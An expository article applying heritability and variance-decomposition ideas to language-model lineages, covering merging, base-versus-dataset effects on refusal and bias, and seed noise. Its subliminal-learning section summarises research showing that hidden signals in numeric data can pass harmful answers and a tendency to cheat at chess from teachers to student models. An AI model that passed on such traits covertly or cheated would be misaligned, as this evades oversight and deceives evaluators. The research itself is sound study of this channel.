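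Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, isolated the epistasis-like part. They scaled two task vectors separately from 0 to 1.2 times their trained strength, giving 49 models for each pair. For each prompt, they predicted the merged model's scores for possible next words by adding the scores from the two single-vector models and subtracting the base's. The prediction therefore includes the curvature of each vector's own effect. They expressed the difference between the predicted and actual probabilities as a share of the merged model's total movement away from the base.

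In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, on code prompts, the interaction was 2.5% of that movement when a code vector was merged with a mathematics vector and 8.5% when it was merged with a safety vector. A random vector of the same length gave 0.4%. These figures are ratios of distances between probability distributions, so they are not estimates of V_I / V_P, but they suggest that most of a merge's effect is additive at this level of detail.

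The interaction also depended on the test. The code and safety pair exceeded the code and mathematics pair by about 6 points on code prompts and by 0.1 on mathematics prompts. When Zhu and colleagues put 60 public code prompts into the template used in training, the contrast between the two pairs fell from 6.9 points to 0.3. In a chat template not used in training, it was 12.5 points. They attribute the fall to a larger denominator, because the training template made both vectors move the model much further from the base. Heritability can likewise shrink because the total variance grew. The measure covers only the first word or word fragment of an answer, and tests that ran the generated code gave contrasts compatible with zero.

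### Merged specialists against their parents

Gilestro tested when a merged model outperforms its parents. In the main design, three LoRA specialists were trained from the same base, one each on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and a program marked their answers. With a base of 0.5 billion weights, the merged model scored 0.65 over all three families of tasks and the best specialist scored 0.59, averaged over five training seeds. With 7 billion weights, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81 over three seeds. With a base from another laboratory, they were 0.66 and 0.61. The biological parallel is the Fisher–Muller effect, in which sexual reproduction brings together useful variants that arose in different individuals.

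Part of the advantage comes from the scoring, because a specialist in arithmetic loses most of its points on the other two families. On tasks designed to be hard, the averaged 7-billion-weight model scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist. *Routing*, which keeps the specialists intact and sends each question to the one trained for it, scored 0.50 and was ahead in all three seeds. With the other laboratory's base model, routing scored 0.33 on hard tasks and averaging scored 0.17. On easy tasks, the large averaged model answered nearly everything correctly in two of the three families, so routing could improve little on it.

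Gilestro attributes the gap to blending. Averaging gives each skill only a fraction of its trained strength, and the loss matters when the base is weak at the task. Routing keeps the parent models separate, so there is no merged offspring and no breeding value to estimate.

The gains are also smaller among ordinary public models, which are rarely clean specialists. Hitit and colleagues took four base models and twelve public derivatives of each, and tested merges of 2 to 12 derivatives on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the best parent, usually by less than 1%. TIES, which did well in Kozodoi and colleagues' experiments, stayed close to the base model in these tests.

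### Conflicting conventions and divergence

To find out which merges fail, Gilestro built 39 pairs of specialists, three seeds for each of 13 training conditions. Some pairs had learned contradictory answers to the same prompts. Others had trained on the same prompts without contradiction, or for longer on unrelated tasks. The merge penalty was the accuracy the merged model lost compared with giving each task to the parent trained on it.

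Before merging, Gilestro put the same questions to both parents and counted how often their answers differed. This disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the later penalty, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically. When Gilestro predicted each condition from the others, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.40. The distance between the parents' weight changes showed no detectable association with the penalty. The angle between the weight changes had been the best predictor in an earlier set of pairs, at 0.60, but that correlation reflected shared training data and fell to 0.03 when Gilestro added pairs that shared prompts without conflict. With 39 pairs, the differences between the predictors are not individually significant, and a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation in the penalty unexplained.

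Two further experiments tested conflict and divergence separately. In the conflict experiment, one specialist learned to sort lists in ascending order when the prompt didn't specify an order, and the other learned to sort them in descending order. At full conflict, the merged model scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 on these prompts in the three seeds, against 0.23 to 0.25 for either parent. In the divergence experiment, the specialists trained on unrelated tasks for 1 to 12 passes through their data. Their weights moved further apart with more training, yet the merged model improved from 0.76 to 0.95. Gilestro concludes that conflicting conventions break merges and divergence does not. In genetic terms, the two sorting orders are alternative alleles of one gene, and a merged model can keep only one.

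Kozodoi and colleagues' results limit that conclusion. When they trained their five experts to five times the best stopping point, simple averaging lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy, although nobody had taught the experts to contradict one another. Real datasets may contain unplanned conflicts, such as different answer formats, which would reconcile the two studies, but neither study tested this.

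Gilestro's six-generation population also shows damage that conflict alone can't explain. Lineages forced to merge with another lineage in every generation fell from 0.65 to 0.27 in accuracy, while those that never merged reached 0.80. Two of the skills used clashing answer formats, "yes/no" and "1/2". Gilestro postponed that pair to the last two generations, but the collapse still began in the fourth. Merging with an ancestor from three generations back, which shared the lineage's conventions, did better, at 0.66.

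### Estimating an additive variance for merges

When plant breeders can't predict the results of crosses from the parents' own scores, they can cross each line with every other line and estimate each parent's average effect on its offspring, called its general combining ability. The part of a cross's result that the two parents' average effects don't explain is specific to that pair.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer merges four models in all six pairs and measures refusal rates of 79% for AB, 63% for AC, 62% for AD, 62% for BC, 47% for BD and 47% for CD. The mean is 60%, and the best-fitting average effects are +12 points for A, +4 for B, −4 for C and −12 for D. The prediction for AB is 60 + 12 + 4 = 76%, against a measured 79%, so its specific remainder is 3 points. Across the six merges, the average effects account for a variance of 106.7 and the remainders for 12.7, so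 the additive share of the variance is 89%.

This calculation does not use a parent's own refusal rate. A model like Choudhary and colleagues' refuser, whose large task vector might outweigh those of most partners, would have a high average effect. Much of its dominance would then count as additive variance, as it does for a rare dominant allele in animals. These effects would depend on the set of partners, so the reference population has to include the partners and the merging method as well as the parents.

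Zhu and colleagues came close to such a design, with 12 of the 15 possible pairs of six tasks. But their measure can't supply average effects, because it gives the size of each departure from additivity without its direction. A breeder needs to know whether a merged model refuses more or less than expected.

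## What counts as environment for a model

Everything that shaped a parent's weights before a developer copied them, including the parent's training data, counts as inherited for the derivative. The derivative's environment is its own recipe plus any noise in the score when someone tests the finished model, such as randomness in its word choice.

### Shared environment

Some of these causes affect only one model, such as the order in which a training run happens to receive its examples. Others affect many models at once. If a developer fine-tunes six base models on the same dataset with the same conversation template, the fine-tuning pushes all six in a similar direction. Geneticists call causes of this second kind *shared environment*, and the usual example is the home in which siblings grow up.

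Shared environment misleads a tester most when it differs from family to family. If one developer made every Llama derivative in a collection and another made every Qwen derivative, the resemblance within each family could come from the base model or from the developer. Developers' common habits produce this kind of resemblance on Hugging Face, where siblings' metadata are more alike than those of parent and child. A tester can add to it by running one family with a system prompt and another without, because the resulting difference will look inherited.

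### Cross-fostering

Animal researchers have the same difficulty separating the effects of genes from those of a mother's care. A litter of mice shares both genes and one mother's milk and care, so either could explain why the pups are heavy. Cross-fostering separates the two by moving some pups from each litter to other mothers soon after birth, so that every nest holds pups from several litters. If siblings in different nests still resemble each other, the cause is something they had before the move. If unrelated pups in the same nest resemble each other, the cause is the nest. The method can't separate the effects of genes from those of the womb, because siblings shared both before the move.

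Cross-fostering is easier with models than with mice, because a mouse pup can grow up in only one nest, while a developer can copy a base model and train each copy with a different recipe. The equivalent for models is to fine-tune each of several bases on each of several datasets, repeating each pairing with several seeds. Pretraining corresponds to gestation, and its effects remain with the base.

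### A crossed experiment with invented numbers

Suppose a developer fine-tunes four bases on three datasets, twice each with different seeds, and measures the refusal rates of all 24 derivatives. The usual model for such data is

z = μ + base + dataset + base×dataset + error

where z is one derivative's refusal rate and μ is the mean over all of them. The base term is the average distance from μ of that base's derivatives, and the dataset term is the same for a dataset. The base×dataset term, or interaction, is whatever a particular pairing adds beyond those two averages. The error is the difference between runs with the same base and dataset, so it combines the seed with evaluation noise. In this table each cell has the two runs' refusal rates in per cent.

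| Base | Dataset X | Dataset Y | Dataset Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 78 | 66, 70 | 64, 62 | 70 |
| B | 64, 66 | 64, 62 | 60, 56 | 62 |
| C | 59, 63 | 57, 55 | 44, 46 | 54 |
| D | 60, 58 | 52, 54 | 52, 48 | 54 |
| **Average** | 66 | 60 | 54 | 60 |

The error variance is calculated first because the other terms need it. The sample variance of the two runs within a cell, which uses a divisor of one less than the number of values, averages 4. For the interaction, the value predicted from the averages for base A on dataset X is 70 + 66 − 60 = 76. The cell's actual average is 79, which leaves 3 points. The squares of the 12 leftovers add up to 48, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives 8. That figure includes half of the error variance, because each cell averages two runs, so subtracting 2 leaves an interaction variance of 6.

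The four base averages have a variance of 58.7. Each averages six runs across three datasets, so their variance includes a third of the interaction variance and a sixth of the error variance, which total 2.7. Subtracting this leaves 56 for the bases, and the same steps give 34 for the datasets. The four components add up to 100, so the base accounts for 56% of the variance, the dataset for 34%, the interaction for 6% and the error for 4%.

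A fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights, so the 56% is an estimate of broad-sense heritability in a population where bases and datasets are paired at random. It is also the expected correlation between two models tuned from the same base on different datasets. Two models tuned from different bases on the same dataset would correlate at 0.34, purely through shared environment. Two models with the same base and the same dataset would correlate at 0.96.

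If a developer used only one dataset, the dataset variance would vanish and the interaction would be indistinguishable from the base. The base's share would then rise to about 62 / 66, or 94%, even though the bases were the same as before. Heritability rises when recipes become more uniform, just as it does in a herd where every cow gets the same feed.

### Swapping instruction data between two models

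*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports a crossed experiment on cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have found in people. In anchoring, for example, a model allocating a budget may choose a larger share if the question first mentions 74%. The bias score compares answers with and without the misleading element and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

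Itzhak and colleagues started with two base models, OLMo-7B, a fully open model with 7 billion weights, and T5-11B, an older Google model with 11 billion. Both have public training data and recipes, and their released fine-tuned versions lean in opposite directions on some biases. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the tuned T5 scored 0.50. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, an instruction dataset of conversations, and T5's had used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2, then fine-tuned each base model on both datasets with LoRA. They used three random seeds for each pairing, which produced 12 models, and tested them on 32 biases.

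Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on the knowledge benchmark MMLU did, and some biases changed sign. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2, for example, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 across three seeds for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Averaging over the three seeds recovered part of the original pattern. The averages correlated with the scores of the released tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

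Three biases show how differently the base and the dataset can share the credit. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

For the framing effect (sensitivity to wording) and belief bias, swapping the tuning data changed scores by at most 0.05, while the base models' scores differed by about 0.3 to 0.4. For the endowment effect (overvaluing what one owns), switching from Tulu-2 to Flan raised OLMo's score by 0.40 and lowered T5's by 0.12, which looks like an interaction between base model and data. But the endowment scores of the T5 model tuned on Flan ranged from −0.51 to 0.34 across seeds, so the interaction may be noise.

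To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and tested whether the points group better by base or by dataset. The silhouette score in the next table is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The Calinski–Harabasz index compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, and higher is better. The Davies–Bouldin index measures how similar the groups are, so lower is better. The k-means algorithm finds groups without labels.

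| Grouping | Silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz | Davies–Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base | 0.104 | 2.753 | 2.036 |
| By dataset | 0.028 | 1.651 | 2.648 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 2.530 | 1.850 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.069 | 3.285 |

The models group better by base than by dataset on all three measures. The same was true when Itzhak and colleagues used 6,000 scores per model, one for each scenario, with silhouettes of 0.066 for base and 0.034 for dataset. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. They also say that grouping by base beats K-means, but K-means ties it on the silhouette and does better on the Davies–Bouldin index.

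The small size of the effect is a bigger problem for their conclusion. A silhouette of 0.1 means the groups overlap heavily. The average distance between two models with different bases was 1.33, only 12% more than the 1.18 between models with the same base. For datasets the difference was 4%. So the base matters more than the dataset here, but much of the variation comes from neither, and the large differences between seeds suggest that a good part of it is error.

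They repeated the analysis on six public models, three derivatives of Llama2-7B and three of Mistral-7B, each tuned on either Tulu-2 or a set of conversations called ShareGPT. The silhouette score was 0.096 when grouping by base model, 0.014 by dataset and −0.001 for random groups. This is weaker support for an effect of base model than it seems, because one group of developers, listed as DICE, made all three Mistral derivatives and none of the Llama ones. Any habit of that group would look like an effect of Mistral. Crossing is meant to remove this problem of shared environment.

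### Why two base models are too few

Two bases are almost useless for estimating the variance among bases. If base effects follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from two bases runs from about a fifth of the estimate to a thousand times the estimate. With four bases it runs from 0.3 to 14 times the estimate, with ten from 0.5 to 3.3 times, and with 25 from 0.6 to 1.9 times. In the invented experiment with four bases, the base's share of 56% could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 95%, taking the other components as known. Extra seeds and test questions make each base's average more precise, but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few bases.

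Itzhak and colleagues name the small number of bases as a limitation. They show that switching between OLMo and T5 makes more difference than swapping the instruction data. Their result can't be used to estimate how much of the variance in a wider population of models is due to the base, especially since they picked the pair for its contrasting biases. Comparing a dachshund with a Great Dane would overstate the variance in height among dogs for the same reason.

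*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows how choosing base models for contrast affects the share of variance explained by the pretraining seed. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models, identical except for the random seed, on statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned them on a new geometric task. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in the outcome among seven models chosen to span the range from worst to best, each fine-tuned with 14 seeds. That share was 73.6% among 43 models chosen at random, each fine-tuned with ten seeds.

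### How much of the variation is luck

Researchers first studied seeds systematically in BERT, a 2018 Google language model that developers usually fine-tuned for one classification task at a time. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it 2,100 times on four tasks (*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, 2020), changing only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the weights. The standard deviation of the score was 0.06 to 0.10 on the three small datasets, partly because some runs failed, and 0.003 on the fourth, which had 67,000 examples. The order and the starting values contributed about equally to the variation. The best run on one task beat a published result for the same model by 7 points, so a developer who tries many seeds and releases the best one can appear to have a better recipe.

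Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, also varied the pretraining seed. For each of five sizes of BERT, they pretrained ten models and fine-tuned each one five times. Overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points. But two models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on 7 to 9% of individual questions, and models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on 10 to 11%. On individual questions, the fine-tuning seed caused two to eight times as much variance as the pretraining seed. To get that ratio, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the fine-tuning noise from the variance between pretrained models, as in the invented table, because that noise makes the pretrained models look more different than they are.

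The pretraining and fine-tuning seeds both introduce chance variation, but only the fine-tuning seed counts as environment, because every model derived from a base inherits the effects of its pretraining seed. Larger and newer models still show both kinds of variation.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a Llama model with a billion weights, fine-tuned on the same harmless dataset with five different seeds, got harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. This was the most extreme case, and fine-tuning raised harmfulness under every seed. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three recipes on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. The largest gap between seeds was 0.023 for the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts and 0.080 for the rate of needless refusals on the XSTest benchmark. These gaps are rough estimates because each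 recipe had only two seeds, but they suggest that the two halves of a refusal trait have different error variances.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of the pretraining seed by comparing ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was mostly stable, with only two outliers among the 50 runs. The runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Accuracy is less stable in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), where a different random start or data order can shift the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights by 2 to 4%. A gap of that size between two base models may therefore come from a single lucky run.

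Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used the most complete design so far in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three base models on each of 25 datasets, then gave all 75 bases the same safety training with two seeds, which made 150 models with a billion weights each. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. After a correction for sampling noise, the failure rates of two models derived from the same base had a correlation of 0.984 across prompts. The correlation was 0.811 for models derived from different runs on the same pretraining data, and 0.779 for models derived from different pretraining data. Repeating a pretraining run with its original seed on other hardware gave a correlation of only 0.844, so a base's identity lies in its trained weights, not its seed number.

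How often a model fails to refuse has different causes from which prompts it fails on. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in the average failure rate, the particular run for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%. The first two are inherited, which would put the base's share at 81%. But all 150 models had the same safety data, so this figure is more like the 94% in the invented example than the 56%. The intervals are also wide (12 to 70% for the pretraining dataset), and the split depends on the program that labels answers as refusals. When Chang and colleagues replaced that program, the pretraining dataset's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%.

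The choice of prompts matters even more. Chang and colleagues also list scores for 12 models, made by pretraining three bases on the same dataset and fine-tuning each with four seeds. On harmless prompts, the models derived from the three bases answered 60.5%, 71.8% and 67.9% on average. By the same calculation as in the invented table, the base accounts for about 86% of the variance. On jailbreak prompts, the same models failed to refuse 48.4%, 48.8% and 49.4%. Seeds alone would produce differences that small, so the base's estimated share is zero. Both estimates rest on only three bases and are very uncertain, but the contrast shows that "the heritability of refusal" is meaningful only for a specified set of prompts.

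They calculate that a single model's average rate is typically 3.4 points away from the mean for its pretraining dataset, and that using three bases with one fine-tuning seed each reduces this error to 2.0 points. Given the shares above, adding fine-tuning seeds on one base could not reduce it much below 2.7 points.

### When the base and the recipe depend on each other

Interaction between base and dataset can reverse the order of two bases. In the invented table, bases C and D both have an average refusal rate of 54%, but C refuses 2 points more than D after training on dataset X and 5 points less after dataset Z. A developer who always uses dataset Z can treat the 5-point difference as inherited, while someone predicting results for unknown recipes should treat it as noise.

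Chance can also affect the derivatives of some bases more than others. In Yang and Park's experiment, the best and worst pretrained models kept their ranks regardless of the fine-tuning seed, and only those near the boundary between success and failure varied much. Among the 12 models of Chang and colleagues, one base's derivatives answered between 67.3% and 68.6% of the harmless prompts and another's between 56.6% and 64.2%. The formula above assumes the same error variance for every base, so it would overstate the uncertainty for the first and understate it for the second.

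Base and recipe can covary, as when the best cows get the best feed, even if every recipe has the same effect on every base. For example, careful developers may choose strong bases and add good data. The next table uses the base and dataset averages from the invented experiment, without interaction or error, and gives each base only one dataset.

| Which base gets which dataset | A | B | C | D | Variance |
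|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All get Y | 70 | 62 | 54 | 54 | 58.7 |
| Strict bases get strict data (A–X, B–Y, C–Z, D–Z) | 76 | 62 | 48 | 48 | 179.7 |
| Lenient bases get strict data (A–Z, B–Y, C–X, D–X) | 64 | 62 | 60 | 60 | 3.7 |

In the second row, the bases contribute 58.7 to the variance, the datasets 33, and twice their covariance 88. Someone who saw only the finished models and their parents' names would attribute all of it to the bases and estimate their variance at three times the correct value. In the third row, developers compensate for lenient bases, so the covariance is negative and the bases look almost identical. Both situations are plausible for public models, and collecting more models doesn't help if developers keep choosing datasets in the same way.

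Crossing every base with every dataset, or assigning datasets to bases at random, sets this covariance to zero only for the parts of the recipe that are crossed or randomized. Itzhak and colleagues crossed the instruction data but kept settings from each base's original recipe. They trained OLMo in batches of 128 examples for about 5,500 steps and T5 in batches of 64 for about 16,000, so the effects of those settings are attributed to the base. Identical settings would not necessarily be fairer, since they might suit one base and work badly for the other. A reasonable compromise is to search for each base's settings using the same procedure and budget.

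## Why heritability does not measure how faithfully a trait is passed on

In the invented crossed experiment, the base's share of the variance rose from 56% to about 94% when developers used only one dataset, although the bases passed on exactly the same weights as before. That share therefore can't measure how well a parent passes on a trait. Geneticists have argued for more than fifty years about what such shares measure, and most of the argument also applies to models.

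### Lewontin's argument

In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued from a heritability of about 80% for IQ scores that the gap between the average scores of black and white Americans must be genetic. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, traced this kind of reasoning to the statistical method itself. His argument runs as follows:

1. Genes and environment produce a trait together. If two men lay bricks for a wall, one can credit each with the bricks he laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, no such division makes sense, and the same is true of a plant's height.
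2. Geneticists therefore change the question and divide the plants' deviations from their mean height into parts, as the model for the crossed experiment does with refusal rates.
3. Each part is an average over whatever the population happens to contain. A genotype's effect is its average over the environments present, and an environment's effect is its average over the genotypes present.
4. A new mix of environments can therefore change the genetic share even if every gene works exactly as before. A small environmental share may mean that the environments hardly varied, or that these particular genotypes don't respond to them.
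5. The shares thus describe one population at one time, and nobody can use them to predict the effect of a new environment.

A trait with a heritability of 1 can still change completely when the environment does. Lewontin points out that inherited disorders of metabolism would otherwise be untreatable. *The Heritability Hang-up* (Feldman and Lewontin, 1975) argues on the same grounds that heritability estimates for IQ can't show whether better schooling would raise scores.

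Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the *norm of reaction* instead, a table or curve of the trait value each genotype produces in each environment. For models, it would be a table of scores by base and recipe. In this invented example, two bases undergo light, medium or heavy fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, and the figures are their derivatives' refusal rates in per cent, without noise.

| Base | Light | Medium | Heavy |
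|---|---|---|---|
| M | 95 | 80 | 45 |
| N | 85 | 80 | 75 |

If half of all derivatives come from each base, the base's share of the variance depends on which recipes developers prefer.

| Recipes in use | Total variance | Base's share |
|---|---|---|
| All light | 25 | 100% |
| All medium | 0 | undefined |
| One third each | 239 | 5% |
| 10% light, 80% medium, 10% heavy | 74 | 1% |

Neither base changes from row to row. The example also shows that environmental variance is not always the amount of variation that would disappear if everyone had the same environment, though it is often described that way. In the last row, if every developer switched to the heavy recipe, the total variance would rise from 74 to 225. If developers kept their mix of recipes but all used base M, it would rise to 141.

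Lewontin allowed one exception, in which the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. Their norms of reaction are then parallel, and the analysis of variance reveals something real about how the causes work. He thought researchers assumed parallel norms far too readily. A small interaction between genotype and environment in one population is weak evidence for them, because that population may cover only a narrow range of environments. He cited data on fruit flies raised at three temperatures, in which the survival curves of many genetic lines crossed.

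He also thought norms of reaction were impossible to measure for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. For models, the table of cell averages from a crossed experiment already contains the norm of reaction, and researchers should publish that table along with the variance shares.

### Two lots of seed

In 1970, Lewontin used an example about seed to illustrate another flaw in Jensen's inference. Suppose a farmer takes two handfuls from one sack of mixed maize seed and sows one in uniformly rich soil and the other in uniformly poor soil. Within each plot, every plant has the same soil, so all the differences in height are genetic and heritability is 1. But the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

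The same thing could happen with models. Suppose two laboratories randomly divide 40 base models between them. One fine-tunes its 20 on data full of refusals, and the other uses data with none. Within each laboratory, the derivatives might differ from one another exactly as their parents did, giving a heritability of 1. If the first laboratory's derivatives refuse 30 points more on average, that gap still comes from the data, apart from any chance difference between the two groups of base models.

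### Perfect transmission with no heritability

Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, call heritability one of the most misleading terms in the history of science, partly because people take it to mean how inheritable a trait is. The usual counterexample is the number of fingers on a human hand. Nearly everyone inherits five, but most of the variation in the number comes from accidents, so its heritability is low.

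Refusal could easily be a trait that is passed on faithfully but does not vary across models. Suppose every base model and every derivative refuses 98% of a set of harmful prompts. Transmission is perfect, but there is no variance, so heritability is 0/0. With 500 randomly drawn prompts per model, the measured rates would scatter around 98% with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. All of that scatter would be noise, so heritability would be zero.

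Now suppose there are 20 base models and someone removes most of the refusals from one of them, so that it and its derivatives have a refusal rate of only 10%. Heritability rises from zero to more than 0.99, even though the other 19 families have not changed and every parent still passes on its refusal rate perfectly.

In the earlier formula O = cG + R, c is the share of parents' differences that reaches their offspring. Faithful transmission requires c to be near 1, with no average shift. Heritability depends instead on how much the parents differ, compared with other sources of variation. In the population where every model refuses 98% of the time, c might be 1 or 0.2, and observing the population could not show which.

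### Counting what offspring keep

One way to measure fidelity directly is to count how many of a parent's features its offspring still have. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) did this for the configuration files of language models on Hugging Face, which list the settings, such as the number of layers, that software needs to rebuild a model before loading its weights. They identified 150,951 parent–child pairs in a January 2025 snapshot. The average child kept 98.2% of its parent's configuration keys (the names of the settings), and the median child kept all of them. For repository tags, which label things like language and licence, the average was 88.4%.

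Ajibode and colleagues calculated these percentages by comparing the names of settings, not their values, so a child with twice its parent's vocabulary still counts as keeping the key for vocabulary size. They compared tags the same way, so a child that replaces an open licence with a non-commercial one still counts as keeping its "license" tag. Many keys also survive because the software can't load a model without them. Unrelated models of the same design probably share most of their keys too, which makes the 98.2% figure weaker evidence of descent.

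Sixty-eight keys are present in all the models. These keys always pass from parent to child, but their presence has no heritability because it doesn't vary from model to model.

### Changing the parent on purpose

If the parents are all alike, a researcher can still estimate c by changing one of them and checking whether its offspring change. Alex Cloud and colleagues did this with distillation in a *Nature* paper from April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to favour a particular animal or tree, had it produce purely numerical data, and trained a student model on the numbers. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, against 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Students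 of a teacher trained to give harmful answers also gave harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Cloud and colleagues call this *subliminal learning*, and Vo and colleagues' owl experiment repeats it over a chain of ten generations. The experiment tests transmission because it has a control group. Both students trained on numbers from the same kind of model, so the 48-point gap between them comes from the difference between their teachers.

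In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected a simpler explanation, that the filter might have missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers can't pick out those associated with a trait better than chance. That makes an obvious reference unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a purely statistical signal.

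Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found such a signal in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted how often a biased teacher began a sequence with each number. They then built new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. In small Pythia models, these sequences produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo models with a billion weights, they produced only 5 to 36%, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in those models.

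In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%, and then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A fresh copy of the original model, trained on those answers, counted correctly 44.1% of the time. A control copy, trained on the original model's own answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. The fine-tuned and original models differed by 70.3 points and the copies trained on their answers by 17.5, which gives a parent–offspring slope of 0.25.

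When Dubiński and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which relate words to one another, in both models, the student reached 59.8%. The slope is then about 0.48, with the untuned model as the control. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at a chess game that it couldn't win honestly. The teacher tried to cheat in every game, and students trained on its number sequences tried in 58.3% of games. Students of uncorrupted or randomly steered teachers tried in at most 7.3%, and the untuned model in 10.9%, which gives a slope of at least 0.57.

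Each of these slopes measures c for one trait and one recipe. None is a heritability, because the researchers created the differences between the teachers. The slopes don't measure how much of the variation in letter counting among public models comes from their teachers, and that share could be close to zero.

A transmission rate depends on the test prompts as well as the training recipe. Dubiński and colleagues trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names, so a tester who used only male names would have recorded no transmission.

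### Does the student need the same starting model?

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Their explanation is that moving one part of a network towards its teacher moves other parts the same way, provided the two networks began almost alike. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that shared starting weights are required, because the teacher acts as an essentially random network when it writes the data. Only a student with the same structures could link the resulting quirks to the same trait.

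Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of 160 million weights, using teachers and students that shared their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, both, or neither. They pretrained two of the models themselves because the public models meant to differ in their starting weights did not. Each teacher learned to prefer an animal and then wrote numbers, and a student trained on those numbers. The table gives the share of runs in which the student was more likely to name the animal than every control student, and the median gain in those runs.

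| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even in the last row, transfer succeeded far more often than chance would produce, and the largest gain was 61 points. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different designs. Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared starting model, though sharing one makes the effect much larger. The results for unrelated pairs call for some caution, because the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

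Using the same model for teacher and student no longer gave an advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than the words it chooses. In that setting, larger models from several families transferred the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. A teacher can therefore pass traits to a student outside its own lineage, and how much it passes depends heavily on how the student is trained.

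A teacher's own trait score also predicts only imperfectly how much of the trait it passes on. Tang and colleagues made teachers from earlier and later stages of Pythia's pretraining. The early teachers already showed a near-perfect preference for the animal, yet they passed on little of it to students from the same stage. The amount transferred between any two stages was close to a teacher factor multiplied by a student factor. Together with a correction for how close the stages were, these factors explained about 95 to 98% of the variation. A cow's milk record differs from her breeding value in a similar way, except that a teacher's value as a parent also depends on the student.

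Transfer through outputs also makes a slope from observed data harder to interpret. *Cultural versus biological inheritance* describes a 1973 result by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman that a trait can appear highly heritable without any genetic influence if parents pass it directly to their children, for example by teaching. A steep slope between teachers and distilled students could likewise come from the teachers' answers or from a base model that both share.

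### In defence of heritability

Lewontin concluded that geneticists should stop looking for better ways to estimate useless quantities. In his 2005 book *Making Sense of Heritability*, the philosopher Neven Sesardić replied that Lewontin had shown only that norms of reaction could cross, not that they do. If they run roughly parallel over the environments people actually live in, the variance shares are informative about causes in those environments. Many other causal findings are also local, such as a drug trial's estimate of an effect for the kind of patients it enrolled.

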